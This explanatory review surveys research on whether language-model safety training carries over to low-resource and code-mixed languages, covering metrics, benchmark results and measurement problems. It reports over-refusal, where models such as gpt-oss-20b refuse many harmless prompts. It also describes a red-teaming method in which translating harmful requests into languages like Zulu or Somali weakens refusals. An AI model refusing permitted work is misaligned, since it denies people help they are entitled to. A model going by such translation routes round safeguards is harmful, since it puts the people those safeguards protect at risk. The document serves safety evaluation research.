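# Whether safety training transfers to low-resource and code-mixed languages

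## What does it mean for safety training to transfer to another language?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model's grammar, factual knowledge and ability to handle dozens of languages come mainly from this stage. However, a model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime.

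Safety training comes afterwards and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and avoid producing harmful text. It usually has two parts. In supervised training, developers pair prompts with the answers they want, such as a dangerous request with a polite refusal, and train the model to reproduce those answers. In preference tuning, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes that answer more likely and the other less likely.

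Both parts need many examples, and most of the examples are in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), attributes this partly to the methods, which require large annotated datasets and a steady supply of human ratings. Most of the world's languages have no such datasets. Even a team that wants to train in another language may start from English data. The review describes one group that ran both parts in Hindi, using preference data machine-translated from English. Test material is also mostly in English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) cites a catalogue of safety datasets in which 78.5% are exclusively in English.

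Safety training transfers when behaviour learned in one language also appears in another without separate training in that language. For example, if developers teach a model only in English to refuse to write a scam email, and it also refuses when asked in Swahili, the refusal has transferred. According to Krasnodębska and colleagues, the assumption that this happens is largely untested.

Outsiders struggle to test for transfer because they seldom know which languages the safety examples covered. A good score in Swahili could mean that English training carried over, or that the company added Swahili examples without saying so. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 top-ranked models with published technical reports. Twenty supported many languages, but the reports for only five described safety training and testing in several languages.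 The other companies may have done such work without reporting it. For most commercial models, then, outsiders can test how safe a model is in a language but can't tell whether that safety transferred from another language.

### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little text in the training data, however many people speak it. Since companies rarely publish their training data, researchers use the public web as a stand-in. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses an existing scheme based on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is a main source of pretraining data for most models. A language with more than 1% of the archive is high-resource, one with 0.1% to 1% is medium-resource, and one with less than 0.1% is low-resource.

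More recent shares come from Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a benchmark of how well models command thirty languages. Here are some of their figures, with the tier that the 1% and 0.1% thresholds imply and the tier that Burkert and colleagues chose themselves (1 is the best supported):

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Tier by threshold | M-GATE tier |
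|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 | high | 1 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | high | 2 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | medium | 1 |
| Thai | 70 | 0.37 | medium | 2 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | low | 2 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | low | 2 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | low | 3 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | low | 3 |

Tamil has 85 million speakers but accounts for about one web page in two thousand. Icelandic has fewer speakers than many cities have residents, yet its share of pages is almost four times Tagalog's. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's low share to the Philippine web being largely in English.

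The last two columns disagree in several rows, which is typical. Burkert and colleagues also consider official support for a language and the attention it gets from the big laboratories, which puts Arabic in the top tier. *Lost in Translation* (2023) classes Hindi, Bengali and Indonesian as medium-resource. Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, in *IndicJR* (2026), rate even Hindi, with some 609 million speakers, as low-resource compared with English. Krasnodębska and colleagues adopt a six-class scheme that takes account of labelled data (text that people have annotated for some task) as well as raw text. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) also uses the 0.1% cutoff, but applies it to a different count of web content and acknowledges that no cutoff is generally accepted. Two studies can therefore both report an average for "low-resource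 languages" while covering almost none of the same languages.

The shares are rough. Common Crawl runs an automatic detector over its pages and records only the main language of each, so a page that mixes Hindi and English counts towards just one of them. Burkert and colleagues warn that the detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. The shares also don't measure quality. According to *Lost in Translation*, web text in less-resourced languages is more often pornographic or nonsensical, and the clean text that remains often comes from a few sources such as Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary proceedings.

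### Code-mixing and romanisation

Many people don't keep to one language when they type. Take a harmless sentence that an office worker in Delhi might send:

*Kal* **office** *mein* **meeting** *hai.*

It means "There is a meeting at the office tomorrow." The words in italics are Hindi, and the two nouns in bold are English. The grammar is Hindi, so *mein* ("in") follows its noun and the verb *hai* ("is") comes last. Linguists call the language that provides the grammar the matrix language, and the one that provides the inserted words the embedded language. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, reserve "code-mixing" for blending inside a clause and "code-switching" for alternation between sentences, though they note that people often use the terms interchangeably. In what follows, code-mixing means using two languages in one message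 or sentence.

The same pattern appears in Nepali and Telugu. *Creating and Evaluating Code-Mixed Nepali-English and Telugu-English Datasets for Abusive Language Detection* (2025) gives examples in which speakers keep the local grammar and use English words, especially for modern or technical things. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 327 studies, cites an estimate that 43% of the world's people are bilingual and another 13% trilingual. Not all of them mix languages in writing, but mixing is common enough that a test in pure Hindi misses much of what Hindi speakers send.

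The example also shows romanisation, which means writing a language in Latin letters when it usually uses another script, such as Devanagari for Hindi. Romanised Hindi has no single accepted spelling, so *mein* may also appear as *me* or *main*. This matters because a model processes text in short fragments, and an unfamiliar spelling breaks into fragments that rarely appeared together in its training data. Mixing and romanisation are separate and can combine oddly. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a large collection of Hindi-English text, includes a sentence that begins in Hindi grammar with "Kal mujhe ऑफिस जाना hai" ("Tomorrow I have to go to the office"), then switches to English grammar to say that the speaker expects trouble with traffic. The English words "office" and "traffic" are in Devanagari, while three of the Hindi words are in Latin letters.

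Natural code-mixed text is hard to collect in the form that tests require, so researchers often construct it. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) starts with Hindi questions and passages and replaces a set fraction of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones. Pronouns, postpositions and forms of "to be" stay in Hindi because bilingual speakers rarely switch those. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) includes versions with 25%, 50% and 75% mixing and deliberately keeps the inconsistent spelling of romanised text.

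### What researchers measure

The commonest measure of refusal is the attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful test prompts that receive a harmful answer}}{\text{all harmful test prompts}}$$

If 200 harmful prompts draw 30 harmful answers, the attack success rate (ASR) is 15%. The word "attack" comes from security research and can be misleading, since the prompt may be a plain question from someone who isn't trying to defeat a safeguard. Deng and colleagues call much the same figure the unsafe rate. A low ASR doesn't by itself prove that a model refuses well, because the remaining answers include deflections, which neither refuse nor comply, usually because the model did not understand the prompt. The answers are also often labeled by an LLM judge, a second language model that may itself be weak in the language.

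Averages over languages can hide large differences between them. Yong and colleagues re-examined published harmlessness scores in ten languages for Vicuna, an open model from 2023. Its average was 69.3 out of 100, but it scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali.

Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model refuses harmless requests. Researchers measure it as the share of harmless prompts the model refuses. A model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR of zero but be useless. Showing that a model has become safer in Tamil therefore requires measuring both its ASR and its over-refusal rate in Tamil.

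Refusal is only one of the behaviours that safety training targets. Toxicity concerns the text a model produces, such as insults, slurs and demeaning stereotypes, and can occur even when the prompt is innocent. Factuality concerns whether answers are true. Krasnodębska and colleagues propose a taxonomy that separates toxic content, help with illegal activities and misinformation. Within misinformation, it distinguishes a model's unintentional fabrications from text meant to deceive. They created it because existing studies name and divide harms so differently, some using a single category and one using 44, that their data are hard to pool.

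Transfer is best assessed separately for refusing requests, avoiding slurs and answering truthfully, because a finding about one is weak evidence about the other two. To refuse, a model has to recognise what the user wants. To avoid a slur, it has to make certain words less likely, whatever the request. To answer truthfully, it needs knowledge that it can access in the language of the question. Yong and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training against toxicity and bias transferred well between languages but refusal training did not.

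### Two opposing expectations

One reason to expect safety training to transfer is that a multilingual model does not appear to keep separate concepts for each language. If it represents a request for help with a burglary in much the same way in English and Bengali, training it to associate that representation with refusal in English should also make it refuse in Bengali. Lemofouet and colleagues cite recent work that supports this. One group found a sparse set of neurons, shared across languages, on which safe behaviour seems to depend, and another found that refusals in different languages align with a common refusal direction in the model's internal activity.

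The contrary prediction is based on the training data. Deng and colleagues observe that a model learns its languages from multilingual text in pretraining, while later safety training concentrates on English and leaves the other languages largely unregulated. For a language with very little text, the shared representation may hardly exist. The model splits the language's words into uninformative fragments and represents the sentence imprecisely, so the representation of a harmful request isn't close enough to that of its English counterpart to trigger a refusal. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude in their review that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably, and most of the studies they cover attribute the problem to this kind of uneven pretraining.

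Burkert and colleagues found that, across the languages they studied, translation quality correlates at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, so each tenfold drop in web text tends to lower quality by a similar amount. They add that the penalty for low-resource languages is shrinking with successive models, so results from 2023 may be of little use for judging a model released this year.

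However, a model that can't follow a question in Dzongkha can't give much useful help with it either, so a lack of training data alone doesn't make a model dangerous. The worrying case is a language the model understands well enough to answer in, but not well enough to apply what it learned about refusing. If such languages exist, a language could become riskier for a while as models improve at it, before it becomes safer. Both expectations could then hold for the same model in different languages.

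### Which languages the research covers

There is little evidence to settle the matter for most languages. Yong and colleagues gathered nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for language technology. They selected papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, discarded the 28% that were about something else, and recorded which languages the rest studied. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, which came second. Smaller languages appeared mostly in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about thirty languages. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never mentioned that the language was English, whereas every paper on other languages named them.

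Yong and colleagues describe the gap as growing, and in absolute terms it is. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But the share of papers that included another language was one of seven in 2020 and 35 of 153, or about 23%, in 2024, much the same as in 2023. The whole field grew rapidly, and work on other languages roughly kept pace from a very low base. The count leaves out machine-learning conferences and unpublished preprints, and it would have missed a paper on toxicity that used neither keyword.

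Krasnodębska and colleagues searched more widely, up to mid-2025, and still found far more datasets for well-resourced languages. The datasets in their 43 studies covered 111 languages, but Chinese appeared in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Tagalog and Burmese appeared in one each. Nearly 90% of the datasets included a language from the best-resourced of the six classes, while under 8% included one from the class with almost no digital text.

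The review by Lemofouet and colleagues focuses on low-resource languages. They selected 50 studies from about 1,500 search results, using a language model for part of the screening and checking its choices by hand. They found that African languages were the worst served, with fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions and little evidence that the usual remedies work in them. They acknowledge that they read only papers written in English, so they may have missed research published locally in other languages.

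## Do models still refuse harmful requests translated into low-resource languages?

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful requests into four low-resource languages and found that GPT-4 answered 79% of them in at least one language. The same year, Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave harmful answers about three times as often in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

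Those models are long out of date. Most newer tests still find that translation weakens refusals, but the effect varies widely. Some models show almost no gap, and a few do better in the low-resource language. In one of the most careful tests, most of the answers that weren't refusals were too garbled to be useful.

### Prompts that are safe in English

The widest recent test covers ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, takes only the prompts that a model answered safely in English and calculates how many of those it answered unsafely in another language:

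$$\text{conditional rate} = \frac{\text{prompts with a safe English answer and an unsafe answer in the other language}}{\text{prompts with a safe English answer}}$$

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts and answers 90 of them safely in English. If 27 of those 90 draw unsafe answers in Hausa, the conditional rate is 27/90, or 30%. The rate excludes the ten prompts that the model failed in English because translation didn't cause those failures. Migone's mean rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model.

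So models often give unsafe answers in translation to prompts they handle safely in English. But the conditional rate is easy to misread because it leaves out prompts that change from unsafe to safe. For example, a model might give unsafe answers to 40 of 100 prompts in English. If 18 of the other 60 turn unsafe in translation, its conditional rate is 30%, the same as before. If 14 of the original 40 also turn safe, the number of unsafe answers rises only from 40 to 44. A model that failed at random on 10% of prompts in every language would have a conditional rate of 10%, despite having no language gap.

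Welo Data (2026) describes Migone as its vice president of research and innovation. The company sells AI training data, so it stands to gain if developers decide they need more of it in other languages. In November 2025, Welo Data (2025) announced results from what appears to be Migone's test, with ten models, 79 languages and 210,000 combinations of model and prompt, or about 265 prompts per model in each language. If it is the same test, the models date from 2025 or earlier.

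Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes how the company took prompts from public English test sets, translated them with commercial software, had people check a sample, and used an automated grader to label the answers. Between English and the low-resource languages, the share of unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points for the worst-affected models. It rose by less than 6 points for a group of models that were unsafe everywhere, even though no model in Migone's paper has a conditional rate below 21.9%. A model can have both a small rise and a high conditional rate if it gives few safe answers in English, or if many of its answers changed from unsafe to safe.

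Migone doesn't present the rates as a ranking either. He calculated them under three conditioning schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes although the answers were the same. Differences in which prompts are counted could explain this. For example, scoring each model on the prompts it answered safely gives every model a different test, while scoring all of them on the prompts that every model answered safely gives a smaller and probably easier one. The study is decent evidence that all ten models have lapses, but its rates are a poor basis for choosing among them.

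Welo Data reports that the odds of an unsafe answer are 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu, and in Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If a model answered 25% of prompts unsafely in the Indo-European group, that would mean roughly 35% to 39% in the others. However, translation software also tends to fail in particular languages, and Migone acknowledges that he can't tell how much this explains why the models share a similar ordering of languages from safest to least safe. Bad translation is a weaker explanation for differences between models, since they all received the same prompts. Those differences remained after every control he applied.

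### Prompts that native speakers wrote or checked

A native speaker checked every prompt in *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026), which reduces the translation problem. Dahir gave four small open models, which anyone can download and run, 100 harmful requests in both English and Somali, a language with 15 to 20 million native speakers. The requests had no added tricks, and an LLM judge sorted the answers into refusals, compliance and unclear output. The last column below comes from a separate set of 50 harmless Somali prompts, whose answers Dahir labelled himself.

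| Model | Refused in English (of 100) | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 32% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 2% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 2% |

Refusals nearly disappeared in Somali for three of the four models, but harmful answers hardly increased. The four models together gave 21 in English and 30 in Somali, out of 400 responses in each language, and Aya's count fell from 17 to 4. Most responses to the Somali prompts were in the wrong language, off topic or incoherent. The models did no better on harmless Somali prompts. Qwen didn't answer any of them helpfully, so its low refusal rate is weak evidence of what it learned from safety training.

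Gemma is the more informative case. It answered harmless Somali questions much better than the other three models and also refused more of the harmful ones. But it complied with ten harmful requests in Somali and none in English. Nine of those ten answers were in coherent Somali, while none of the other models' compliant answers were. This is consistent with the concern about languages a model has only partly learned, though nine answers from one model are weak evidence.

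Several features of the test could have widened the refusal gap. Three of the models, including Gemma, were compressed, which may have weakened their Somali more than their English. The English prompts came from two well-known public test sets, HarmBench and AdvBench, which may have been in the models' training data, whereas the Somali versions were new. Dahir also translated the prompts and checked the judge himself. He agreed with it on all 74 answers he compared, but he attributes this partly to the answers being easy to tell apart, and he plans to bring in a second native speaker.

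Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that a much more capable model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused harmful prompts less often in four West African languages than in English. It refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a language with about two million speakers. Faruna notes that the order roughly follows how much text each language has online. But each language had only 14 prompts, so one prompt changes a refusal rate by about seven percentage points, and the gap between Yoruba and Igala is about three prompts.

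The prompts also differed in framing. The English ones were blunt requests, while Faruna wrote the others with local cultural framing. He argues that the intent is the same and that a well-trained model should refuse both. That is a fair expectation, but the 90% is a poor baseline because some of the drop may come from the framing. He maintains that language is the dominant factor, though the published rates don't separate its effect from that of framing. How he counted refusals is a bigger worry. His program looked for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could record a refusal written entirely in Yoruba as compliance.

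He defines his summary measure as the share of English refusals lost in the other language, which for Igala would be 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. But the published figure is 0.55, which is the difference between the two refusal rates.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports different results for Yoruba. An earlier Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an ASR seven percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, and its ASR in Nigerian Pidgin was within a point of its English one. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, had an ASR of 18% in English and 41% in Yoruba. Three of the six models looked considerably safer in Yoruba, but the study attributes this to poor comprehension. Aya 101 had the largest drop in ASR, at 35 points, and a comprehension score of only 0.28. The two Gemini results may differ because of the model version, but the differences in prompts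 and scoring are at least as likely an explanation.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) offers evidence on whether a capable model can be safer in a low-resource language than in English. The study tested three leading models of late 2025 in English and Hausa. It used 60 harmful requests set in Nigeria, on subjects such as local fraud schemes, and native speakers drafted the Hausa versions. Each request appeared in four forms that placed it differently in time, which made 240 prompts per model in each language. The table gives the share of safe answers, first for all four forms and then for the plain present-tense requests.

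| Model | All forms, English | All forms, Hausa | Plain requests, English | Plain requests, Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 30.8% | 61.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.4% | 27.9% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.1% | 44.6% | 40.0% | 48.3% |

Claude gave more safe answers in Hausa than in English, and Gemini did too, by a smaller margin. GPT-5.1 gave far fewer, and its share of safe answers to plain requests halved. Across the three models combined, 36% of answers were safe in English and 34% in Hausa. Changing the time in which a request was set had a much larger effect, with the combined share of safe answers ranging from 15.6% to 57.2%.

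I wouldn't lean heavily on Claude's advantage, which amounts to 18 prompts out of 240, drawn from only 60 underlying requests.

 

Said and Sani suggest that Claude refuses more in Hausa because it is less certain of what the request means. If so, it should also refuse harmless requests more often in Hausa, which would make this over-refusal rather than better judgement. All 60 of their requests were harmful, so their test can't show whether it does.

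Said and Sani also calculate a conditional rate like Migone's. Of 259 answers that were safe in English, they count 35 that became unsafe in Hausa, or 13.5%. This rate must be too low, because GPT-5.1 alone went from 109 safe answers in English to 74 in Hausa. That means at least 35 of its answers became unsafe, but they list only 18. If their counts for the other two models are right, the overall rate is at least 20%.

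### Has the gap narrowed since 2023?

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) suggests that models now refuse translated harmful requests more reliably than they did in 2023. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, gave unsafe answers to none of 75 English prompts and to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. The note contrasts this with the 79% for GPT-4 in 2023 and attributes the difference to two more years of multilingual safety training.

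The contrast greatly overstates progress, because the 79% counts a request as answered if it succeeded in any one of four languages. The rates for the individual languages were 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani, an average of about 35%. In Bengali, which both tests include, GPT-4 answered 13% of harmful prompts in 2023 and Llama answered 11%. Even that comparison is rough, because the tests used different prompts and labelled answers differently, but it gives little sign of progress.

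Even so, there was a real gap in 2023. When Yong, Menghini and Bach combined four high-resource languages in the same way, counting an attack as successful if it worked in any of the four, the success rate was 11%. Lemofouet and colleagues still cite the 79% in their 2026 review, next to a figure of under 15% for high-resource languages. The 15% limit applies to each language separately, but the combined rate of 11% is also below it.

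Many of these studies test Llama-3.1-8B, so its results show how much the findings depend on the measure used. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested it on 200 unsafe prompts in English and 11 other languages, and it refused significantly less often in nine of the 11 than in English.

| Test of Llama-3.1-8B | Measure | English | Other languages |
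|---|---|---|---|
| Dahir | Refusals | 100% | 7% in Somali |
| Dahir | Harmful answers | 0% | 12% in Somali |
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | Unsafe answers | 0% | 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali |
| *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* | Refusals | 97.5% | 80.6% in Bengali, 69.5% in Turkish |
| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* | ASR | – | 23 points lower in Yoruba than in English |

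The two direct counts of harmful answers agree fairly well, at roughly one prompt in ten. The refusal rates range from 7% to about 80%, largely because the model produces so much unusable Somali. The amount of text online doesn't fully explain the results, since Turkish has more than Bengali and still did worse.

In the same 11-language test, Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused harmful prompts consistently across languages. But it also refused more harmless prompts in the other languages than in English, between 13.0% and 23.7% compared with 6.4%.

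Some reported compliance rates are still high. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the larger Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and 92% in Tajik. WildGuard, a guard model, labelled the responses. But in Dahir's tests, the smaller Qwen failed to refuse 75 of 100 Somali prompts and complied with only four. If the Tajik answers were similarly garbled, the share that would help someone do harm could be far below 92%.

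Results for more recent open models are mixed. In one comparison in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models gave harmful answers to translated prompts 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as to the English originals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b strongly refused harmful requests but also refused 32% to 45% of harmless ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B was one of the few models to combine a low attack success rate on HarmBench with few needless refusals.

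The strongest commercial models do better still, at least in the languages tested. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested 14 models on 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 for safety both in English and overall. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower overall than in English, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. These differences are slightly understated because the overall score includes the English prompts. For the three other languages alone, Gemini's drop would be about 0.16.

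Harder prompts might expose small differences that perfect scores hide, and three languages are a narrow basis for conclusions about Somali or Igala. Still, the scores show that not every model becomes less safe when the user switches from English. GPT-5.1's result in Hausa, only months earlier, is a good reason not to assume that the same holds in low-resource languages.

### What developers and governments test

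The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) gives guidance on testing models in several languages for severe risks from advanced cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the guidance, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, and tests for these severe risks are especially concentrated in English.

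The Forum also distinguishes between a model and the commercial chatbot built on it, which most of the academic studies don't do. The chatbot usually has other components, which may include guard models that screen requests and responses. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer in Yoruba, the model may have failed to refuse, the guard model may have failed to recognise the request, or both. The remedy depends on which failed, so the Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Dahir's Somali results come from models running alone, so a product built on one of them could behave better or worse.

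Since nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests tiers. A few priority languages would get full testing, a further group would get basic testing, and low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety and some targeted research. Tests of deliberate attacks would cover more languages, because an attacker can pick any language, however few people use it. This makes sense as security planning, but ordinary speakers of Somali or Igala would be relying on the least thorough testing.

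Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test with public bodies from the European Union and seven other countries, including Kenya and Japan. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested safeguards against five categories of harm. Protection against jailbreaks (deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards) was consistently the weakest, especially outside English.

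The joint test also found that LLM judges disagreed materially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of text online, so a judge can be unreliable even in a well-resourced language. Most of the studies above relied on automated labels, so this problem could affect nearly every percentage they report. In *A Translational Note*, for instance, the 24% unsafe rate for one group of Yoruba prompts rests on six answers that no Yoruba speaker had checked.

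In February 2026, the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognised the need to strengthen models' multilingual abilities and to develop tests for under-represented languages and cultures. In its guidance, the Forum recommends that such tests report separate results for each language, dialect and type of harm, along with how often the human raters disagreed, and warns against relying on a single overall score. Better reporting won't by itself fix the tools built to handle multilingual safety problems, which Mustafa and Wu observe often inherit the language imbalance of their training datasets.

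## How much of the measured gap is a failure of safety?

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 8% of harmful prompts in English and 23% in Bengali. Its safety training may work less well in Bengali, but other factors can also raise or lower the measured rate. The translator may have turned some harmful prompts into harmless ones, which the model was right to answer, and the judge may have mislabelled some of the Bengali answers. The model may also have misunderstood some prompts, which would hide part of the problem because an answer to the wrong question rarely helps anyone do harm.

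### Separating the model from the prompt

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, use item response theory, a method from exam design. It estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together, from a record of which students answered which questions correctly. Here the students are language models, and a correct answer is a safe one. The questions are the 315 harmful prompts that Deng and colleagues assembled in 2023, in English and nine other languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

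The Stanford group tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most of the models at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, producing about 1.9 million answers, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each was safe. Zhang and colleagues then fitted this formula:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[(\theta+\delta) - (\beta+\gamma+\tau)]\big)$$

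The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first inner bracket describes the model and the second describes the prompt:

- θ is how safe the model is in English.
- δ is how much safer or less safe this model is in the other language.
- β is how hard it is to answer the prompt safely in English.
- γ is how much harder the language makes every prompt for every model.
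- τ is how much harder this prompt is in this language, once the other terms are accounted for.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. With α = 1, a fairly safe model (θ = 1) answers an easy prompt (β = −1.5) safely in English with probability σ(1 + 1.5) = σ(2.5), or 0.92. If the prompt is translated, with δ = −0.2, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.8, the first bracket falls to 0.8 and the second rises to −0.4, so the probability falls to σ(1.2), or 0.77.

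These invented values give the unsafe rates of 8% and 23% from the start of this section. The number inside σ fell by 1.3. Most of that drop comes from τ, which is specific to this prompt, and only 0.2 comes from the model's own weakness in the language. If a better translation brought τ to zero, the unsafe rate would be 12%.

The fit can separate these terms because many models answer the same prompts. When one model fails Bengali prompts that the others handle, the fit attributes the failures to δ. It attributes them to τ when nearly every model fails a Bengali prompt but not its English original.

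This only works if some prompts are about equally hard in every language, which gives a fixed scale for measuring the others. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test to pick 40 such prompts. In simulations, the test worked well when translation made some prompts harder and others easier. But when translation made half of them harder and none easier, 60% of the prompts the test picked were unsuitable, which is worse than picking at random. If translation generally makes prompts harder, the fit could attribute the added difficulty to the wrong term.

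### Models that are least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest unsafe rate in English. They were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. GPT models more often showed the expected pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

Much of this "English reversal" comes from Grok, whose models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap was largest for the versions that answer without a separate reasoning step, at 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. DeepSeek contributes much less, because its unsafe rate was about 3% overall and differed little between languages.

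Many of the 22 configurations are the same model at different settings, so they aren't independent findings either. With one configuration per model, six of 16 were least safe in English. Zhang and colleagues ran a second set of prompts and again found 22 configurations with this reversal, this time out of 53. But eight Grok configurations had dropped out of the group and eight GPT configurations had joined it, so the reversal seems to depend on the prompts as well as the model.

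Grok might look safer in Bengali because it understands Bengali less well. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini check Grok's answers in four languages for signs that it hadn't understood. It flagged about 2.2% of the answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Leaving those out changed the unsafe rates by less than a percentage point. The rate for Javanese, the most affected, rose from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% for English. The researchers also read 300 pairs of answers from the reversed configurations and found detailed help in English alongside short refusals in the low-resource language.

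The check would have missed some misunderstandings, because GPT-4.1 mini was told to pass any answer that engaged with the prompt's content. A fluent answer to a misread question could count as genuine. The model also flagged 288 of 50,400 English answers as failing to understand English, which suggests that some of its flags were mistakes. Still, the hand-checked refusals make it hard to attribute the whole reversal to poor comprehension. Zhang and colleagues don't have an explanation for the reversal.

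### Mistranslated prompts

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but a few very bad translations produced some of its most extreme values. One English prompt is about stealing a car, but its Bengali translation asks how to warm up a car. The judge labelled 57% of the answers to the Bengali prompt unsafe. If the models were explaining how to warm up a car, those answers weren't safety failures. The English prompt accounts for seven of the 15 highest values of τ, each in a different language.

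Native speakers rated 945 of the translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, about 11% in total. Native translators supposedly wrote this test set, so the prompts in studies that relied on unchecked machine translation may well be worse.

Some of the 315 English originals have problems too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of them as harmless or open to a harmless reading. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Refusing to answer that question is a mistake, but the refusal counts as a safe response.

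Even a perfect translation can change what a prompt means to a reader. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts with excellent translations and extreme τ values, and linked 12 of them to cultural differences. For instance, a request for someone's US Social Security number may not look like a privacy violation in a country without an equivalent number. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues treat cultural differences only as a plausible contributor.

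Prompts written from scratch in each language would avoid many of these problems, but few test sets have them. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks and found only eight with entirely native-written data. But if the Bengali and English prompts are different, a difference in unsafe rates may come from their content.

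### Answers that neither refuse nor comply

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses human-corrected translations and records misunderstandings separately. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba, each with more than ten million speakers. The first of its three main sets of harmful prompts is a direct translation of a standard English set of 100. The second adapts the same 100 to African settings, with local names and institutions. The third has 343 prompts that Nigerian writers composed in English and native speakers then translated and adapted.

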